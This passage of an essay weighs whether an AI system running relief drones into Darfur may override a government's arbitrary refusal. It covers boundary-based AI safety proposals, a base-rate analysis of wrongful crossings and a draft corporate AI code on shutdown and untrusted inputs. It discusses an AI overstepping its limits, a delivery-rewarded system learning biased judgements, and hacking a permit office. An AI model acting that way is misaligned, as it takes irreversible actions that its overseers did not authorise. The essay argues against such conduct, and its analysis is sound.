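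States that send information abroad also restrict what comes in. In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, arguing that they spread propaganda for the invasion of Ukraine. The ban has some basis in Article 20 of the Covenant, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, but Iran's officials make a similar argument when they describe Starlink as a weapon. In July 2026 the ITU Board considered a Russian complaint that deliberate signals from Ukraine were disrupting satellite television and civilian communications in Russia. The Board urged Ukraine to obey the rules on harmful interference. Ukraine has a better reason for jamming than most governments because it is fighting an invasion, but its supporters cannot easily object to jamming in principle.

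A state could answer the charge of hypocrisy by applying the same rule to the broadcasts it sends abroad and those it receives. It might admit foreign broadcasts that disclose their funding and ban only those that incite violence. The United States took a step in this direction in 2017, when it made the company behind RT's American channel register as a foreign agent but did not ban the channel.

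Supplying unlicensed satellite internet terminals is harder to defend on these terms, because the United States also requires licences for terminals at home. The United States could argue for an exception when a government has cut off all other communication with the outside world, but it would have to accept the same exception if a foreign company sent unlicensed terminals to Americans during such a shutdown.

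## Should an AI system treat an arbitrary refusal as void?

In every case from Biafra to Gaza, people decided to make the crossing, whether they were pilots, doctors or ministers. An AI system could face the same decision. Suppose a relief agency uses one to dispatch cargo drones from Chad to a hungry town in Darfur. The townspeople want the food, but Sudan's government forbids the flights without giving a reason, and all the evidence available to the system suggests that the refusal is arbitrary. Should the system send the drones anyway?

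Under the law that applies to states, a wrongful refusal still counts as a refusal. The designers of an AI system could choose a looser rule if they trust the system to weigh evidence well, or a stricter one if they fear it would repeat a mistake in many places at once.

### Boundaries as a safety rule

Some AI safety researchers want to forbid AI systems from breaching the boundaries of people, and perhaps of institutions and nations, without consent. Designing a system to follow such a rule would be much easier than teaching it all of human values.

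The AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space, or of an abstract space such as a computer network. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Critch does not count every constraint or social norm as a boundary. He treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. To respect a bacterium, a machine would only have to leave its membrane intact, without working out what the bacterium wants.

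David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made the idea part of a larger proposal for safe AI, which the British government funded with about £50 million. Under the proposal, people would keep a very capable AI system confined and use only the plans it produces that provably meet a list of safety criteria. One criterion is that a plan must not violate humans' natural boundaries.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, davidad said his ultimate goal was to state precisely the rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agreed "to first order" that the relevant boundaries are those around humans, to some degree those around plants and animals, and maybe those of nations and institutions.

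### What counts as piercing a boundary

The usual mathematical tool for describing a boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens an inside from an outside. A person's blanket might consist of what she senses and what she does. If it screened her perfectly, someone who knew her present thoughts and the state of the blanket could not predict her next thought any better by also studying the world around her. The amount of extra information that gets through a real boundary measures how far it falls short of perfect screening.

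davidad defined piercing in January 2024, in a reply to questions about *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. His definition compares two models of the same person, built from the same parts. One model lets the outside world affect her only through the usual channels, such as sight and hearing. The other allows any influence at all. An action pierces her boundary if it makes the restricted model predict worse, relative to the unrestricted one, than it would have without the action.

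For example, a nurse wants a reluctant woman to accept an injection. If he persuades her by talking, both models can predict her answer, because his arguments reached her through her ears. If he releases a sedative gas into the room, the restricted model still predicts that she will refuse, while the unrestricted model, which can link the gas to her decision, predicts that she will give in. The difference between the predictions shows that he has pierced her boundary.

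A reader asked davidad about seven borderline cases, and several of his answers bear on relief. He said that withholding a cure from a dying person is "definitely not" a violation, because an omission does not change what would otherwise have happened. Giving someone resources is probably not a violation either, as long as the recipient has the usual control over whether to accept them. He also said that destroying all of a person's food sources without touching her body is "almost surely not" a violation. He concluded that a safe AI system would also need a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food.

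Sealing a person inside her house with concrete probably violates her boundary, because people can normally walk out into the street. But if she is already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete does not violate it again.

A patient may want a surgeon to cut her open and remove a tumour, but a machine that simply protected skin would stop the operation. In the February dialogue, davidad therefore hoped for what he and Critch call boundary protocols, which would let people consent to having a boundary crossed. He said he did not yet see how to fill in the mathematical details.

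### When the people accept and the government refuses

davidad's answers concern individuals, so applying them to a closed border is an inference from his definitions and not his own argument. On those definitions, the drone flight to Darfur would probably not pierce the townspeople's boundaries, because they could take the food or leave it. If only people's boundaries count, the system may fly. If Sudan's border counts too, the flight crosses it without consent. The answer therefore depends on the "maybe" that davidad attached to nations.

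His plan has a similar problem with illness. According to an explanation in the compilation, the plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's boundary. If nations have the same kind of boundary, a famine that a government inflicts on one of its own provinces is like a cancer, and an AI system would have to leave it alone.

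Counting only individuals' boundaries does not solve the problem. Going by davidad's answer about food sources, a government that burned a district's crops would almost surely not pierce anyone's boundary. Starting a siege probably would, because it shuts people in, but tightening it a year later might not. Boundary violations are a poor measure of hunger, which is why davidad wanted separate goals for food and water. Designers would still have to decide whether feeding people takes priority over respecting a border, which the theory of boundaries does not settle.

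Critch's definition also fits awkwardly with the law. At Bab al-Hawa, the crossing from Turkey into Syria, opposition forces held the Syrian side, so the government's refusal did not physically separate anything. Its legal right to refuse looks more like the social norms that Critch excludes. A machine that located boundaries by observing causes and effects would place the government's boundary at the front line, which would in effect match the view of lawyers who think an armed group's consent is enough.

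A reader of the February dialogue suggested that where several boundaries are possible, as with property or a community's sovereignty, designers could adopt the ones that current law protects. Syria's boundary would then be its border again, but designers would also face the lawyers' disagreement about whose consent matters there.

Even the recipients' own consent can mislead an AI system. Another reader pointed out that a cell lets in some viruses much as it lets in nutrients, and that the two are hard to tell apart without referring to what the cell prefers. Similarly, in the CIA's vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, people consented to the injection but not to the intelligence operation.

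One critic argued that any definition of a membrane will either leave easy ways to hurt someone without piercing it or count so much ordinary contact as piercing that whether contact is acceptable depends entirely on implied consent. This may be too sweeping for a single person, whose skin is a fairly clear boundary. It is largely right for relief, because everyone can see that the convoy crosses a border and the dispute is about who may agree to the crossing.

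### Four rules for an AI system

Designers could make the host government's refusal final, or let the recipients' consent override it. They could also let the AI system ignore any refusal it judges arbitrary, or let only an outside body override a refusal, on named routes, with inspection and an expiry date. The table applies each rule to three past cases, as if an AI system had directed the relief.

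| Rule | Myanmar, May 2008 | Northern Syria | Eastern Ukraine, August 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's refusal is final | Waits for the generals to agree | Waits for Assad to agree, even after the Security Council's vote | Stops at the border |
| The recipients' consent is enough | Flies to any village that wants help | Crosses as soon as people ask | Drives in |
| The AI ignores refusals it judges arbitrary | Probably flies | Probably crosses well before 2014 | Depends on whose account of the delay it accepts |
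| Only an outside body may override | Waits, because the Council did not act | Crosses from July 2014 to July 2023 | Stops at the border |

Treating a host government's refusal as final would have stopped Russia's uninspected trucks. In Myanmar it would have done less harm than people feared at the time, since the predicted epidemics never came, although some villages waited weeks for food. In Syria it would have done great harm, because millions of people came to depend on the trucks that crossed under the UN Security Council's mandate.

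A rule based on the recipients' consent gives the best result in Syria and the worst in Ukraine. People in Luhansk had good reason to accept Russian buckwheat, but their acceptance was not evidence of what Russia intended. The rule also leaves out people elsewhere in the country, who may lose their aid when the government retaliates against the agency that crossed the border.

An AI system that judged refusals would have found Syria's fairly easy to assess, since the Council eventually called it arbitrary. Myanmar's would have been harder, because in mid-May 2008 the system would have had the same warnings of disease as the UN secretary-general and could have accepted too much risk to prevent deaths that were not going to happen.

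The Ukrainian case is more worrying. Ukraine had accepted a convoy in principle, but Russia accused it of holding up trucks carrying perishable food. An AI system run by Russia using Russian files could have concluded in good faith that Ukraine was obstructing relief.

Letting an outside body override a refusal gives acceptable results in Ukraine and, for nine years, in Syria. An AI system could also apply the safeguards in the Syrian mandate, because it could check them without assessing anyone's motives. It would need to know whether a crossing was on the list, whether an inspector had sealed the load and whether the authorization had expired. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the outside body to act. The Council did nothing to override Myanmar's generals, and a Russian veto ended the Syrian mandate while people in Idlib still needed the food.

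### How often a good judge would be wrong

An AI system that usually judged refusals correctly would still make many wrongful crossings if most refusals were justified. Suppose that 20 of 100 refusals are arbitrary and 80 are justified, and that the system classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. If it sends aid across the border whenever it judges a refusal arbitrary, it will cross in 18 of the arbitrary cases and 8 of the justified ones. So 8 of its 26 crossings, or 31 percent, will override a government that was justified in refusing.

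More generally, let *b* be the share of refusals that are arbitrary, and let *a* be the system's accuracy, assumed to be the same for arbitrary and non-arbitrary refusals. The share of its crossings that are wrongful is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)].

| Arbitrary refusals per 100 | Accuracy | Crossings | Wrongful crossings | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
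| 20 | 90% | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 5 | 90% | 14 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 20 | 99% | 20.6 | 0.8 | 4% |

Greater accuracy in identifying arbitrary refusals helps a great deal, but it would be hard to measure. Testing the system would require a large set of refusals with agreement on which were arbitrary, and courts have hardly ever ruled on whether a particular refusal was. For the same reason, no one knows what share of refusals are arbitrary.

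These numbers do not prove that the system should stay out, because the good done by 18 rightful crossings would outweigh the harm done by 8 wrongful ones unless the average wrongful crossing did at least 2.25 times as much harm as the average rightful one did good. That could easily happen, since a single wrongful flight might give cover to an arms shipment or lead a government to expel agencies that feed far more people than the flight could.

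The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Copies of one AI model with similar evidence are more likely than separate charities to make the same mistake. If the model wrongly judges refusals to be arbitrary when they rest on intelligence the government cannot publish, it could override nearly all such refusals.

Developers could make the errors worse by rewarding a system for completed deliveries, which may unintentionally train it to judge refusals arbitrary. The legal tests make this easier because they include unreasonableness and allow outsiders to presume that an unexplained refusal is arbitrary. Such a system could treat every late reply from a ministry as an unexplained refusal.

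Suppose this bias leads the system to detect 19 of 20 arbitrary refusals instead of 18, but also to misjudge 30 percent of the 80 justified ones. The system would then cross the border 43 times, 24 of them wrongly. An agency that watched only delivery figures would think the system had improved, because those figures would look better than before.

A host government has the opposite incentive, to call every refusal necessary. The risk that AI systems will be biased is therefore a reason to want a judge outside the dispute, but it does not make the government's judgment more reliable.

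### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has drafted a strict rule of deference for its own models. It published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of public consultation. The draft covers the company's MAI models but not other models it hosts. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

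*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Microsoft's code ranks above the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), which rank above users' preferences. A model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, so a good purpose does not entitle it to work around the rules. It must never resist interruption or shutdown. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. The stopping condition resembles the expiry date on the Council's mandate for Syria.

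Under the draft, models should also give no authority by default to web pages, files, tool outputs or messages from other AI systems. This would be a useful safeguard for the drones in Chad. Neither an email announcing that Sudan had agreed to the flights nor a legal opinion declaring the refusal void would be enough to launch them. Anyone could forge the email, and a lawyer who wanted the flights to go ahead could write the opinion.

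According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), models may not expand their goals on their own, and neither operators nor users can override the ban on helping with cyberattacks. If a ministry's permit office didn't answer an aid agency's request, the agency's model would not be allowed to break into the office's computers and issue the permit itself, even if the ministry's silence was arbitrary.

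But a host government has no place in the draft's chain of command. If Russia had been the operator in August 2014, a model that did only what its operator wanted would have sent the trucks into Ukraine. Hennis notes that the chain of command does not change anyone's legal obligations, so Russia would still have been responsible, but that would have done little to protect Ukraine. Designers who want an AI system to respect a host government's refusal need a separate rule, because obedience to the operator does not guarantee it.

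### What strict deference would cost

The best argument for strict deference to a government's refusal is that outsiders can check whether the system complied. They can see whether a drone crossed a border without permission, but they cannot easily tell whether the system judged the government's reasons honestly. A government may also be more willing to admit a relief agency's machines if it knows they will leave when told to.

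Deferring to an arbitrary refusal leaves people without help. In the months after the UN lost the Al Yarubiyah crossing into Syria, deliveries that needed the government's approval reached only half of the hospitals that had depended on the crossing. If AI systems ran such supply lines and always deferred to the government, a ministry could stop deliveries by not answering requests for approval.

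Davidad's view of omissions could hide this harm. If failing to help never counts as a violation, a system that always stays out will have no violations on its record. A reader of the compilation gave an extreme example, in which an AI system runs the whole economy until humans have forgotten how to support themselves, then stops and lets them die without crossing a single boundary. The compilation's author replied that if the system had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. By that reasoning, a system that had fed a town for years would have a duty to its people not to simply stop on the day the government withdrew consent. It might warn them early or build up stocks inside the country, as the UN did in north-west Syria.

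An AI system that defers to a refusal it thinks arbitrary can still ask the government for reasons, look for a route the government already permits, and give the evidence to people who can challenge the decision. These steps would do some good even if the system was wrong about the refusal, whereas a wrongful aid flight could do lasting damage. The system should therefore contest an arbitrary refusal but leave any decision to override it to people.

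A separate question is whether an AI system may help people who have already decided to cross, as church pilots did in Biafra and French doctors did in Afghanistan. If agencies relied on AI systems for planning and transport, and those systems refused to assist any unauthorized operation, governments could stop such people much more easily. Designers could instead let a system plan a route for a charity that has made its own decision and accepts the consequences. The law treats donors similarly, since a state may fund an NGO that has chosen to enter a country but may not send it there.

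This distinction would be easy to abuse. A charity that always follows the system's advice has not really made its own decision, and a government planning to use an aid convoy as a pretext could set up a charity to make the request. The system could reduce the second risk by helping only those who publish what they are carrying and let a neutral body inspect it. Some honest groups would fail that test, as the doctors in Afghanistan would have.
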